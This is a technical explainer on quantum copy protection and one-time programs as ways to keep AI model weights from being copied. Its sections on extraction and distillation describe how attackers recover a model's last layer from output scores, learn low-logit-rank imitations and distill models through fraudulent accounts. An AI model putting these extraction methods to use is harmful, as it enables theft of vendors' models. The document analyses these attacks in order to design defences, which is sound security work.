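Unclonable encryption no longer protects the weights once someone decrypts them. Copy protection is meant to avoid decryption. The vendor encodes a program as a quantum state. A customer can use the state to run the program on any input, as often as they like, but nobody can turn it into two working programs. Aaronson proposed the idea in 2009. Applied to an AI model, it would let a licensee or a data centre answer queries without holding readable weights.

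### The piracy game

Cryptographers define copy protection with the same kind of splitting game as unclonable encryption, except that the attacker divides a protected program between Bob and Charlie. A referee then sends each of them a challenge, usually an input to the program, and the attacker wins if both answer correctly. Bob can always take the whole program while Charlie guesses, so the attacker can always win as often as someone without the program can answer a single challenge. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does more than negligibly better than this baseline, which is one half for a yes-or-no question and practically zero for forging a digital signature.

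The referee needs a rule for what counts as correct, and it should accept answers that differ from the original model's but are equally good, because a stolen model that gave them would still be worth having. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, by Scott Aaronson, Jiahui Liu, Qipeng Liu, Mark Zhandry and Ruizhe Zhang, addresses the same difficulty for digital signatures, where one message can have many valid signatures and a pirated signing program may produce valid ones that the original never would. The paper's definition lets the vendor specify a test, such as running the signature checker, and accepts any answer that passes. A vendor of language models would need a test for good replies, which is much harder to write.

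Bob and Charlie can receive the same challenge or two independent ones, and a scheme can be safe in one case but not in the other. Suppose a decryption key is made of two separately protected keys, and the sender encrypts each one-bit message under one of them at random. The attacker gives one key to Bob and the other to Charlie. If they receive the same ciphertext, one of them can read it and the other has to guess, so both are right half the time, which is no better than the baseline. If they receive independent ciphertexts, each has the key he needs half the time and guesses otherwise. Each is right with probability 3/4, so both are right with probability 9/16, which is above the baseline. A thief could divide a model made of separate specialist parts in the same way.

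*Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*, by Amit Behera, Alper Çakan and Vipul Goyal, analyses a scheme with the opposite weakness. Each ciphertext carries one of R public labels. An attacker can destroy the key to obtain ordinary bits that decrypt every ciphertext with one chosen label. Bob and Charlie both get these bits, plus a shared guess to use for all other labels. If they receive the same ciphertext, they win with probability ½ + 1/(2R), or about 53% for 16 labels. With independent ciphertexts, the same attack wins only about 28% of the time. Identical challenges are realistic because a television company, for example, sends the same encrypted broadcast to every subscriber. Behera and colleagues propose a definition for decryption keys that covers both kinds of challenge and implies all seven earlier definitions.

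A thief might also settle for a copy that works only some of the time, so the definition needs a threshold. Counting how often each half answers correctly is not enough, because the halves can be entangled. Aaronson, Liu and colleagues give two examples, in which P is a working program and D is a dud. In the state

(|P⟩|D⟩|0⟩ + |D⟩|P⟩|1⟩)/√2

each half answers correctly half the time, although only one working program exists. In the state

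√(1/3) |P⟩|P⟩ + √(2/3) |D⟩|D⟩

each half is right only a third of the time, yet with probability one third the attacker has two perfect copies.

Their solution is a measurement that returns a program's success rate p and leaves the program in a state with that success rate, so repeating the measurement gives the same p. In the first example the two halves never both pass. In the second they both pass a third of the time, which counts as piracy. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (Çakan and Goyal, 2025) sets the threshold for passing just above the guessing baseline. The chance that both halves pass must be negligible even when the margin above the baseline is as small as one over any fixed power of the security parameter. A scheme that meets this standard rules out badly degraded copies as well as perfect ones.

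### How a coset state unlocks a program

Çakan and Goyal use essentially the same construction that Coladangelo and colleagues published in 2021. The vendor picks a random subspace A and two shifts, s and s′, and prepares the corresponding coset state, which serves as the customer's key. The vendor also obfuscates a checker that recognises strings in A + s and in A⊥ + s′, and picks a secret pseudorandom function F, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key.

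To protect a function f, the vendor writes a program that takes an input x, a string v and a bit b:

- If b = 0 and v is in A + s, the program returns f(x) ⊕ F(x), where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit.
- If b = 1 and v is in A⊥ + s′, it returns F(x).
- Otherwise it returns nothing.

The vendor obfuscates this program and gives it to the customer with the key. The program is made of ordinary bits, so anyone can copy it. For an AI model, those bits would contain the weights, so the obfuscation has to hide them, and the program has to be useless without the key.

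The four-bit coset state from earlier shows how a run works. The key is

½(|0001⟩ − |1101⟩ + |0111⟩ − |1011⟩),

and suppose that f(x) = 1011 and F(x) = 0110 for the customer's input. The customer sets b = 0 and runs the program on all four strings in superposition. Each string is in A + s, so each gives the same output, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. Reading that output reveals nothing about which string produced it and leaves the key undisturbed. The customer runs the computation backwards to clear the workspace, then applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit of the key. The key is now a superposition of 1000, 0110, 1001 and 0111, all of which are in A⊥ + s′. With b = 1, every one of them gives 0110. The customer undoes this computation too, applies the Hadamard gates again to restore the key, and adds the two outputs: 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011, which is f(x).

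The customer never learns a valid string. An attacker who measures the key learns one, say 0001, and can copy it freely, but it unlocks only masked answers, which are useless without the mask F(x). Measuring in the other basis gives a string such as 0110, which unlocks only the masks. With just four bits, an attacker could get lucky and measure 0111, which is in both cosets and unlocks both. With hundreds of bits, the chance of this is negligible. Two working programs would each need access to both the masked answers and the masks. An observer could then interrupt Bob's program partway through a run to read off a string from one coset, and do the same with Charlie's program for the other coset. That would win the coset game that Culf and Vidick proved almost impossible to win.

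This protection requires the customer to run the whole program, including the model, on a quantum computer. Simpler quantum states would not work as the key. The single-qubit states in Wiesner's banknotes and the Pauli scheme need no entanglement, but an attacker who can repeatedly test such a state can learn it completely, as in the adaptive attack on Wiesner's money. Anyone who can run a protected program and check its answers can test its key this way.

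### Removing the answer from the code

With real code instead of an oracle, the attacker holds a program that contains f, and the proof has to show that the code itself doesn't give the answers away. Most such proofs require f to be puncturable, meaning that someone can alter its code to hide the value at one chosen input while the function works everywhere else. Pseudorandom functions have this property, and so do suitably designed signing and decryption keys. (Whether a neural network has it is a separate problem.)

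The proof replaces the program with one that contains the answer to the challenge only in a locked form, which only a string from the right coset can open. The program's outputs do not change, so indistinguishability obfuscation prevents the attacker from noticing the replacement. Anyone who still answers the challenge must have used a valid string. Older proofs then had to extract full strings from both Bob and Charlie, which was difficult because their parts can be entangled, and extracting a string from one part can ruin the other. The techniques that solved this problem worked only for independent challenges.

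Behera and colleagues avoid extraction by asking for a single bit. After the split, the referee gives Bob and Charlie the same two non-zero strings, u from A and v from A⊥. Each must add the number of 1s that u shares with s′ to the number that v shares with s, and say whether the total is odd or even. In the four-bit example, where s = 0001 and s′ = 1000, suppose u = 1100 and v = 0001. Then u and s′ share one 1, and so do v and s, so the total is even. The answer stays the same if s is replaced by any other string in A + s, or s′ by any other string in A⊥ + s′, so one person with the intact state can always find it.

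Two separated people cannot. For a state of q qubits, their chance of both being right is at most

½ + ½√(2^q/((2^q − 1)(2^(q−1) − 1))).

With 256 qubits, the advantage over one half is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁸. The required bit is the value of a Pauli string on the coset state, so the argument behind the Pauli encryption scheme also applies here. The three proved this bound with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

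### Which programs cryptographers can protect

Aaronson's original result covers every program that an efficient quantum algorithm cannot learn from its inputs and outputs. It relies on a quantum oracle, an ideal black box that performs a quantum operation, and it rules out only attackers who more than double the number of copies they hold. Aaronson, Liu and colleagues removed that restriction and needed only a classical oracle, which vendors could try to replace with obfuscated code. No such replacement can be secure for every unlearnable program, because Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa have since found contrived ones that no scheme can protect.

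Plain-model results cover fewer programs but apply to actual code. Coladangelo and colleagues protected decryption keys and puncturable pseudorandom functions in 2021. Çakan and Goyal extended protection to a wider class, in which the altered code may fail on all inputs related to the challenge, not just the challenge itself. Their challenges need only be hard to guess rather than uniformly random, which is closer to how people use software. By early 2026, two teams had protected all puncturable functions against independent challenges.

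In August 2026 Behera and colleagues did the same for identical challenges. They also gave the first plain-model protection, under the natural definition, for point functions, which return 1 on a single secret input and 0 on all others, as a password checker does. Aaronson had singled out these functions in 2009, but protecting them took another 17 years because they are hard to test fairly. A useful challenge has to include the secret input, so Bob's and Charlie's challenges are always linked.

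Aaronson, Liu and colleagues also offer a weaker alternative, copy detection, in which the program can run on an ordinary computer. The vendor prepares a quantum banknote that anyone can verify and embeds its serial number in the program as a watermark. A copy is legitimate only if its owner can show a genuine note with the matching number. To pass off a second copy as legitimate, a pirate would have to forge the note or change the watermark without ruining the program. Applied to a model, this would expose a licensee who openly resold the weights, but not a thief who ran them in private, because the thief would never need to show a banknote.

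### Why the output has to be predictable

In the worked example, reading the output left the key intact because all four strings gave the same answer. Suppose the program instead produced a superposition of several answers, and the most likely one had a probability of 60%. By the gentle-measurement bound, reading that answer could shift the key by a distance of √0.4, or about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a single query might ruin the key.

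Aaronson suggests selling several copies of a program's quantum state as a bundle if the program has a right answer but sometimes misses it. The customer runs all of them and takes a majority vote, which makes errors so rare that the bundle lasts for a very large number of runs. However, a customer who can tolerate slightly more errors can give half the bundle to a friend, and both can then run the program. Voting also doesn't help with a language model that writes a different reply each time, because no reply gets a majority.

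A language model normally calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random. The protected program could instead apply a second secret pseudorandom function to the prompt and use the result in place of random numbers. The same prompt would then always get the same reply, while replies to different prompts would look as varied as before. A user who wanted another reply could add a number to the prompt. The vendor would also have to fix the order of the arithmetic, because GPUs can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

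### Best-possible protection

Proofs for puncturable functions mostly don't apply to ordinary software. *How to Use Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Coladangelo and Gunn, 2023) gives the example of video games, because it is hard to prove anything useful about how a game's outputs depend on its inputs. The same is true of large neural networks. The paper proposes a method that protects any program at least as well as the best possible scheme for that program, even if nobody has found that scheme.

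The method is quantum state obfuscation, which turns a program that may include a quantum state into another quantum program that computes the same function. If two programs compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Suppose some unknown scheme can copy-protect f. The vendor could in principle protect f with that scheme and then obfuscate the result. Pirating the obfuscated version is at least as hard as pirating the protected program, since anyone who held the protected program could obfuscate it themselves. The obfuscated version still computes f, so no efficient attacker can distinguish it from a direct obfuscation of f. An attack that worked only on the direct obfuscation would distinguish the two, so the vendor can skip the unknown scheme and obfuscate f directly.

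Because this guarantee is relative, obfuscation doesn't help if no scheme can protect a particular model, and the method gives no way to tell whether that is the case. For puncturable functions, however, Coladangelo and Gunn prove that the obfuscated program is copy-protected. In some cases their proof also needs unclonable encryption for messages longer than one bit. Ananth and colleagues have now supplied such encryption without assumptions for one-bit messages.

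Nobody has yet proved that quantum state obfuscation is possible in the plain model. Coladangelo and Gunn built it with a quantum oracle that they did not know how to replace with real code. In *Quantum State Obfuscation from Classical Oracles* (2024), Bartusek, Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan built it with only a classical oracle, for programs that, except with negligible probability, give one fixed answer to each input. They conjecture that the construction remains secure when ordinary obfuscated code replaces the oracle. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that later work extends the oracle construction to arbitrary quantum circuits.

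### Obfuscation that resists quantum computers

All the plain-model results for copy protection described here assume an indistinguishability obfuscator that quantum computers cannot break. The obfuscator built from well-founded assumptions does not qualify, because one of those assumptions, about bilinear maps, fails against quantum computers. As of August 2026, nobody knew of a quantum-resistant version with equally good foundations, according to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026). *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) notes that building copy protection without obfuscation is also a major open problem, because copy protection generally implies quantum money that anyone can verify.

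Several candidates start from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving a large system of linear equations after someone has added small random errors. Solving LWE amounts to finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. These candidates also make further assumptions that cryptographers have tested much less. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists three such candidates and a newer one based on both NTRU, an older lattice problem, and Equivocal LWE, a new variant of LWE.

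On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems. It exploits the algebraic structure that designers give some lattices to speed up cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm solves some structured versions of LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For the standards now in use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

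Copy protection mostly relies on unstructured LWE, which the algorithm does not affect. CIRG adds that Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices. The NTRU-based obfuscator is more exposed because NTRU lattices have an algebraic structure similar to that of the lattices the algorithm attacks, and anyone relying on it should check whether the attack carries over. Using structured lattices to speed up the other candidates would also be risky. Several copy-protection proofs assume subexponential security, which usually means that even attackers with nearly exponential running time fail. A quasi-polynomial attack contradicts that assumption for every problem it solves, even if it is too slow to run in practice.

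### Protecting a fleet of machines

The basic game gives the attacker one protected program, but a busy model runs on thousands of machines. If the vendor gave every machine the same coset state and program, an attacker who controlled two machines could measure one machine's coset state in the standard basis and the other's in the Hadamard basis. In the four-bit example, this might give 0001 and 0110. Anyone with those two ordinary strings could get both the masked answers and the masks, and run the program on an ordinary computer forever. *Multi-Copy Security in Quantum Cryptography and More* (Çakan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) warns that in most existing schemes, two colluding users can convert protected software into ordinary bits that nobody can trace.

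Multi-copy security guarantees that an attacker with k protected programs cannot efficiently produce k + 1 working ones, for any realistic k. If thieves took over a data centre with 10,000 protected copies of a model, they could not leave all 10,000 running and also take a working copy with them.

The vendor can generate each copy independently, with its own subspace and its own obfuscated program. Early schemes of this kind supported only a number of copies fixed in advance, and their keys and programs grew in proportion to that number. *Unclonable Cryptography with Unbounded Collusions and Impossibility of Hyperefficient Shadow Tomography* (2023) removed the limit for decryption keys, signatures and pseudorandom functions, assuming subexponentially secure obfuscation and LWE. Its proof for unlearnable programs in general relies on a classical oracle. Çakan and colleagues later found a general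 way to extend protected decryption keys from one user to many, requiring only ordinary security from the obfuscator. A protected decryption key could guard an encrypted weight file, but the weights, once decrypted, would again be ordinary bits that can be copied.

Identical copies would be more convenient for a data centre, because any machine's copy could replace any other's. Ananth and Goldin (2025) show in *Less is More* how to build such copies from any scheme that is secure for independent copies, assuming only that quantum-resistant pseudorandom functions exist. Each machine receives the same superposition of all the versions the vendor could have generated, each tagged with an n-bit number. They prove that t of these identical states help an attacker no more than t independent versions would, apart from an error of about t²/2ⁿ. For 10,000 machines and 128-bit tags, that error is about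 3 in 10³¹.

Multi-copy security only prevents the number of working programs from increasing. A thief could still take one of the 10,000 copies, leaving the operator with 9,999 and a machine that no longer works. The vendor also needs the ordinary weights to make each protected copy, so a readable set must exist wherever the copies are made. Copy protection could therefore guard the machines that serve a model, including a licensee's, but not the cluster that trains it or the facility that issues the copies.

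## Testing whether an AI model is the kind of program that can be copy-protected

Copy protection could guard a fleet of machines only if it works for the model they run. Some programs provably can't be copy-protected, and the theorems about actual code cover only programs with a particular structure. Cryptographers wrote these theorems with cryptographic functions in mind, so applying them to a neural network takes some inference.

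### Programs whose answers give them away

When Aaronson first proposed copy protection, he pointed out that it can't protect a function that can be reconstructed from its answers to a manageable number of inputs. A customer can run the protected program on any input, so they can collect those answers, work out the function and write an ordinary program that computes it. Anyone can then copy that program and run it without the quantum state. No scheme can prevent this, because every scheme has to give the customer correct answers.

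Cryptographers call a function learnable if someone can efficiently reconstruct it from its inputs and outputs alone. For example, suppose a function multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a secret weight and adds up the results. An attacker who sets one input to 1 and the rest to 0 gets that input's weight, and can get all the weights with 1,000 such queries.

Aaronson's oracle theorem is a partial converse, since its proof turns a successful pirate into a learner that has no protected program and can only query the function. The learner prepares its own random-looking quantum state, gives it to the pirate in place of the real one, and uses its queries to imitate the oracle. The pirate cannot distinguish these from the real state and oracle, so it still produces working programs. The learner has then reconstructed the function from the answers to its queries.

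### Unlearnable programs that still cannot be protected

The oracle theorem left open whether real code could protect every unlearnable program. Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, proved that it cannot. Their counterexample relies on the fact that someone who holds a program can run it on an encrypted input, while a remote user cannot. With fully homomorphic encryption, anyone who has a program and an encryption of x can compute an encryption of the program's answer to x without learning x or the answer.

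Their program contains two random secret strings, a and b, and works as follows:

- On the input 000…0, it returns an encryption of a, the public encryption key and a locked program.
- On the input a, it returns b.
- On every other input, it returns 000…0.

The locked program takes a ciphertext and decrypts it with a secret key stored inside. If the result is b, it releases the key. Otherwise it returns nothing. Obfuscation hides the program's contents from anyone who doesn't know b.

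A remote user can get the encryption of a but cannot decrypt it, and can obtain b only by guessing a. If the strings are 128 bits long, each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and even a quantum search would take about 2⁶⁴ queries. Someone who holds the program can instead run it on 000…0 to get the encryption of a, then run it again on that encrypted string. The result is an encryption of b, which they feed to the locked program to get the secret key. They can then decrypt both strings and write out the whole program as ordinary code.

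The attack works however the vendor protected the program, because it only requires the program to run. If the program is a quantum state, the attacker encrypts that state and carries out the quantum computation under encryption. The recovered code is almost certain to be the same every time, so the attacker can also restore the quantum state by gentle measurement. This rules out even software leasing, a weaker form of protection in which the customer must eventually return the program.

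The proof assumes that learning with errors is hard for quantum computers and that homomorphic encryption for quantum programs exists. Known versions of that encryption rely on learning with errors and a circular-security assumption, roughly that it is safe to encrypt a secret key under itself. The result doesn't contradict the oracle theorems. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (Coladangelo, Majenz and Poremba, 2020) explains that the classical oracle those theorems use to protect a function could be used to build an ideal obfuscator for it, and such obfuscators cannot exist in general.

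An ordinary neural network does not output an encryption of its own secrets or a locked program that unlocks when given the right answer, so this attack does not apply to it. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* suggests watermarkability as a test for whether a program is safe from such attacks, and conjectures that every watermarkable program can be copy-protected. A program is watermarkable if its owner can embed a mark that nobody can remove without ruining the program. Ananth and La Placa's program fails this test because an attacker can always recover the original, unmarked code. A language model would pass only if its mark survived in a new model trained on its replies, so the result also depends on how much an attacker can learn from those replies.

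### What queries recover from a language model

Learnability is a property of a family of functions, since anyone who already knows a function can write it down without querying it. For a language model, the family would be all the models the attacker thinks the vendor might have trained. The attacker could use the model's answers to queries to recover the exact weights, build another program that computes the same function, or train a cheaper model with similar abilities. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) also lists parameter recovery separately from distillation.

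Exact recovery has worked for small models and for one part of large ones. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that a moderate number of queries is enough to extract linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered some of the weights of production language models.

The recovered weights came from the last layer, which is unusually easy to extract. This layer might turn an internal list of 4,000 numbers into scores for 100,000 possible next tokens, so every list of scores lies in the same 4,000-dimensional space. An attacker who collects slightly more than 4,000 lists of scores can work out that space, and from it the last layer, up to a change of coordinates. The earlier layers are harder to recover because the network applies nonlinear steps between them.

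Recovering a full set of weights from text alone would take an enormous number of queries. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, so recovering a terabyte of independent weights would require at least 480 billion tokens of output, even if every token revealed something new.

However, a thief does not need the exact weights. Rearranging the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, gives a different file that computes the same function. The formal definition of copy protection also concerns the function, so an attacker who reproduced the function by any means would completely defeat the protection. Recovering only the last layer would not be enough to do this.

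Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, gave what they believe is the first proof that an efficient algorithm can learn a realistic mathematical stand-in for a modern language model. They consider a table with one row for each prompt and one column for each pairing of a continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the model's score for that token after the prompt and continuation. The table has rank d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. An attacker who knew those d rows could describe any new prompt with d numbers and predict how the model would continue it. They prove that if the table is close enough to rank d, an attacker who can get the model's scores after any text can efficiently build a program that behaves almost like the original.

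Real models meet this condition only loosely. The three researchers measured OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and found that the error of the best rank-d table fell roughly as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about 1,000 times higher. The theorem needs the error to fall as a large power of 1/d. Even with a power of 1, doubling the rank would halve the error. They also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and produced a rank-4,000 imitation. Its stories are more or less readable, though one includes the nonsensical phrase "soundly looked down the newspaper".

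The theorem also requires that the attacker see the scores themselves. If the attacker sees only sampled text, recovering even a table of rank 2 can require solving a problem that is widely believed to be intractable. A vendor can therefore block this method by making the program return only text. The results so far fall well short of reproducing a large model's function, but they don't prove that doing so is impossible.

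### Distilled copies and the referee's test

Distillation is a more immediate threat because it aims only for similar abilities. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation campaigns they attribute to six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024 or earlier. According to them, DeepSeek used replies from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train V3 and R1, and Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring this data. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called similar accusations from the White House "pure slander".

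Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. If each Claude exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the minimum needed to recover a terabyte of weights, so these campaigns were copying the models' abilities rather than their weights.

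Sources disagree about how good the copies are. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), a White House memorandum said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match US capabilities at a fraction of the cost. The Washington Examiner reported that distilled models lack the originals' full capabilities. The copying methods are also improving. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes attacks that need fewer questions because they choose the most informative ones, and one that reproduces a model's safety behaviour along with its abilities.

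Whether distillation defeats copy protection in the formal sense depends on the referee's test in the piracy game. If the referee accepts only the exact reply the original model would have given, a distilled model will usually fail, because it will rarely match a long reply word for word. The original may then still count as unlearnable, and the vendor's scheme could meet the formal definition even though a competitor has a distilled model that does much the same work.

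Now suppose the referee accepts any reply that is as good as the original's. A distilled model that passes this test often enough counts as a pirated copy, and the attacker made it using only the original's answers. Aaronson's argument then applies, and no scheme can protect the model. The oracle theorem in *New Approaches* covers either test, but only if nobody can learn to pass it. Copy protection can therefore protect at most the part of a model's ability that distillation fails to reproduce.

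Giving a licensee a protected program could make distillation easier. The agencies advise AI companies to watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the replies those accounts receive. A licensee that runs the program on its own hardware has no account to suspend and can query the program as often as the hardware allows.

Running a model on a quantum computer doesn't prevent extraction either. In *QuantumLeak*, Fu, Yang and Chu (2024) extracted small image classifiers that ran as quantum circuits on IBM machines with up to 27 qubits. They submitted images, recorded the probabilities the circuits returned and trained substitute circuits on the results. Hardware noise gave some accidental protection, as copies made with an older method were up to 10% less accurate than the original. Combining several substitutes improved the copies' accuracy by 5% to 7%.

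### Hiding one answer in a network that generalises

An AI model that nobody can learn might still not be covered by the plain-model theorems, most of which require a puncturable function. Ananth and colleagues describe a version of this requirement for programs with many acceptable answers. In their version, code altered to hide the value at one input must not help an efficient attacker find any valid answer for that input.

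Pseudorandom functions meet the requirement because their values look unrelated. A standard design starts with a secret seed and a generator that expands any seed into two new ones, labelled 0 and 1. Expanding three times produces a tree with eight end points, which are the function's values on the inputs 000 to 111. To hide the value on 101, the vendor keeps only the seeds labelled 0, 11 and 100. The first gives the four values on inputs that start with 0, the second gives the values on 110 and 111, and the third is the value on 100. Anyone with these seeds can compute seven of the eight values, but the eighth still looks random to them. For a function with 128-bit inputs, 128 seeds are enough to hide one value in this way.

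Trained neural networks, by contrast, are useful because their answers follow patterns, which lets them answer questions they have never seen. Suppose a vendor altered a model so that it could not respond to "What is the capital of Australia?" Anyone with the altered code could still get a valid answer by asking the question in French and translating the reply.

Çakan and Goyal's theorem allows the altered code to fail on all inputs related to the challenge, but for a language model it is hard to say which prompts are related. Golowich and colleagues cite earlier work that generated a language model's replies to certain prompts by querying it only on unrelated ones. If that is possible in general, a vendor would have to disable much of the model to hide a single answer. The plain-model theorems therefore don't obviously cover language models. This is an inference from the definitions, not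 a proof that protection is impossible.

A vendor could make a model technically puncturable, but this would do little to protect its weights. The earlier design for repeatable replies used a secret pseudorandom function to choose among the possible next tokens. The vendor can puncture that function without changing the network. Someone with the altered code would have all the weights but could not tell which of many plausible replies the original would have given to the hidden prompt. If the referee accepts only the exact wording, the model counts as puncturable. But a scheme could meet this standard by copy-protecting the pseudorandom function and publishing the weights. Two thieves could then both run the network and get good answers, and the scheme would still count as secure because they could not both reproduce the original's wording.

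Puncturability is a stronger condition than unlearnability, because anyone who could learn a function from its answers could query the punctured code and work out the missing value. A large language model's function may well be too complicated to learn exactly but too regular to puncture.

### Protection that does not need puncturing

A scheme may be secure even for programs that nobody can puncture, because puncturing is only a method of proof. The oracle theorem in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* requires only that the function be unlearnable. Its scheme separates the masks from the masked answers, as the coset construction does, but keeps them in two ideal black boxes. If Bob's half of a pirated program never used the box of masked answers, it would have to contain a learned version of the function, because the masks alone reveal nothing about it. That would contradict the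 assumption that the function is unlearnable. The same argument applies if Charlie's half never used the box of masks. Bob's half must therefore use the masked answers and Charlie's half the masks, so the proof can extract the two forbidden strings much as it does for coset states.

This is the best theoretical case for copy-protecting a model, provided the model is unlearnable under a test its owner cares about. In practice, the vendor would have to replace both black boxes with obfuscated code. Ananth and La Placa's result shows that this replacement fails for some programs. No such attack is known for neural networks, but there is no proof of security either.

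Coladangelo and Gunn's best-possible copy protection doesn't require puncturing either, but it guarantees only that a program is protected as well as any other scheme could protect it. If a distilled model can already do nearly everything the original can, even the best possible scheme has little to protect.

### A cryptographic gate in front of the model

A vendor could also avoid the problem by copy-protecting something simpler than the AI model. *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (2023) notes that cryptographers have copy-protected signing, decryption and pseudorandom functions in the plain model. The vendor could use any of these small functions as a gate, which a user must compute before getting an answer from the AI model.

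With a signing gate, the model stays on the vendor's server, which answers only signed requests. Each customer receives a signing key as a quantum state and cannot split it into two working keys. This would hinder some of the account sharing in the agencies' advisory, which describes teams of developers using the same premium subscriptions. But one key holder could still sign and forward requests for other people, and a thief who broke into the server could still copy the weights, which are stored there as ordinary bits.

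The vendor could instead require a licensee who runs the model locally to pass a copy-protected password check. Coladangelo and colleagues built such a check from Wiesner's single-qubit states. The vendor encodes a random string in qubits, using the password to choose the basis for each one, and supplies a hash of the string, a short fingerprint for recognising it. The program measures the qubits in the bases given by the user's password and checks the result against the hash, all in superposition so that the qubits can be reused. Storing the state requires no entanglement, but computing the hash in superposition requires a full quantum computer. The proof guarantees only that pirates fail about once in 10,000 attempts, and the plain-model protection for point functions published in 2026 is far stronger. But even strong protection wouldn't help much here, because a licensee who can edit the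 surrounding software can delete the check.

The gate therefore has to supply something the model cannot work without. A copy-protected decryption key meets this requirement for an encrypted weight file, but only until the file is first decrypted. A more durable design would combine the network and a masking function in one obfuscated program that returns f(x) ⊕ F(x) on input x, where f is the model and F is a pseudorandom function. The customer would hold F as a copy-protected quantum program and use it to remove the mask. Only F would need a quantum computer, while the obfuscated network could run on ordinary ones. A thief could copy the obfuscated program but would get only masked answers from it.

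The obfuscation would then have to hide the weights inside code that anyone can copy and study, which indistinguishability obfuscation alone does not guarantee. To prove that the weights stay hidden, a cryptographer would again face the difficulty of replacing the network with code that doesn't reveal the missing answer. If the vendor leaves the network outside the obfuscated program, the gate protects only its own key, and a thief who reaches the weights can copy them and run the model without the gate.

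## Rationing the use of a model with one-time quantum tokens

A licensee who holds a copy-protected model cannot duplicate it but can query it without limit, which is enough to distill it. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed one-time programs, which run on one input of the user's choice and then stop working. With such programs, an owner could let customers run a model on their own machines and still limit how many replies they collect. Ordinary software cannot work this way, because the user can copy it before the first run. A quantum version needs a component that nobody can copy and that a single run destroys.

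### Tokens that sign once

*Quantum Tokens for Digital Signatures* (Ben-David and Sattath, 2023) turns the subspace states of quantum money into tokens that can sign one message each. The owner gives the user a subspace state |A⟩. To sign a 0, the user measures it in the standard basis and gets a string in A. To sign a 1, the user measures it in the Hadamard basis and gets a string in A⊥. The string is the signature, and anyone with a checker for the two sets can verify it.

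With the four-qubit state used earlier, the signature on 0 might be 1100 and the signature on 1 might be 1110. Nobody can sign both bits, because of direct-product hardness. The string 0000 again does not count. It comes up a quarter of the time with four qubits but almost never with 256.

Signing a longer message takes one such state per bit. Two different messages of the same length differ in at least one bit, so signing both with the same token would require both kinds of string for that position. Three tokens can therefore sign three messages but not four. The owner can also test a returned token without using it up, as with a quantum banknote, and could refund it if it is unused.

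### One query, step by step

Gunn and Movassagh (2025), in *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, used signature tokens to build one-time programs, with generative AI in mind. The owner writes an ordinary program that contains the model, the signature checker and a hash function H, which turns any input into random-looking bits. Given a prompt x and a signature z, the program works as follows:

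- If z is not a valid signature on x, it returns nothing.
- Otherwise it computes H(x, z) and runs the model on x, using those bits wherever the model needs random numbers.

The owner obfuscates this program and publishes it. Suppose a user wants a reply to the one-bit prompt 0. The user measures the token, gets the signature 1100, and enters 0 and 1100 into the program, which returns a reply. Entering them again gives the same reply. Any new reply requires another valid signature, but the measured token now contains only 1100.

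The user must also be unable to find a second signature on the same prompt, such as 0110, because it would produce a second reply. An earlier version of Gunn and Movassagh's paper omitted this requirement, an error they corrected after a reviewer spotted it. Subspace states meet the requirement.

The quantum part of the query ends when the user measures the token. The model runs on an ordinary computer, whereas a copy-protected model has to run entirely on a quantum one. The token's size depends on the length of the signed message and the desired level of security, not on the size of the model. A user with a long prompt could keep the token small by signing a short fingerprint of the prompt. The owner must give every token its own subspace, for the same reason that copy-protected machines cannot simply share one coset state.

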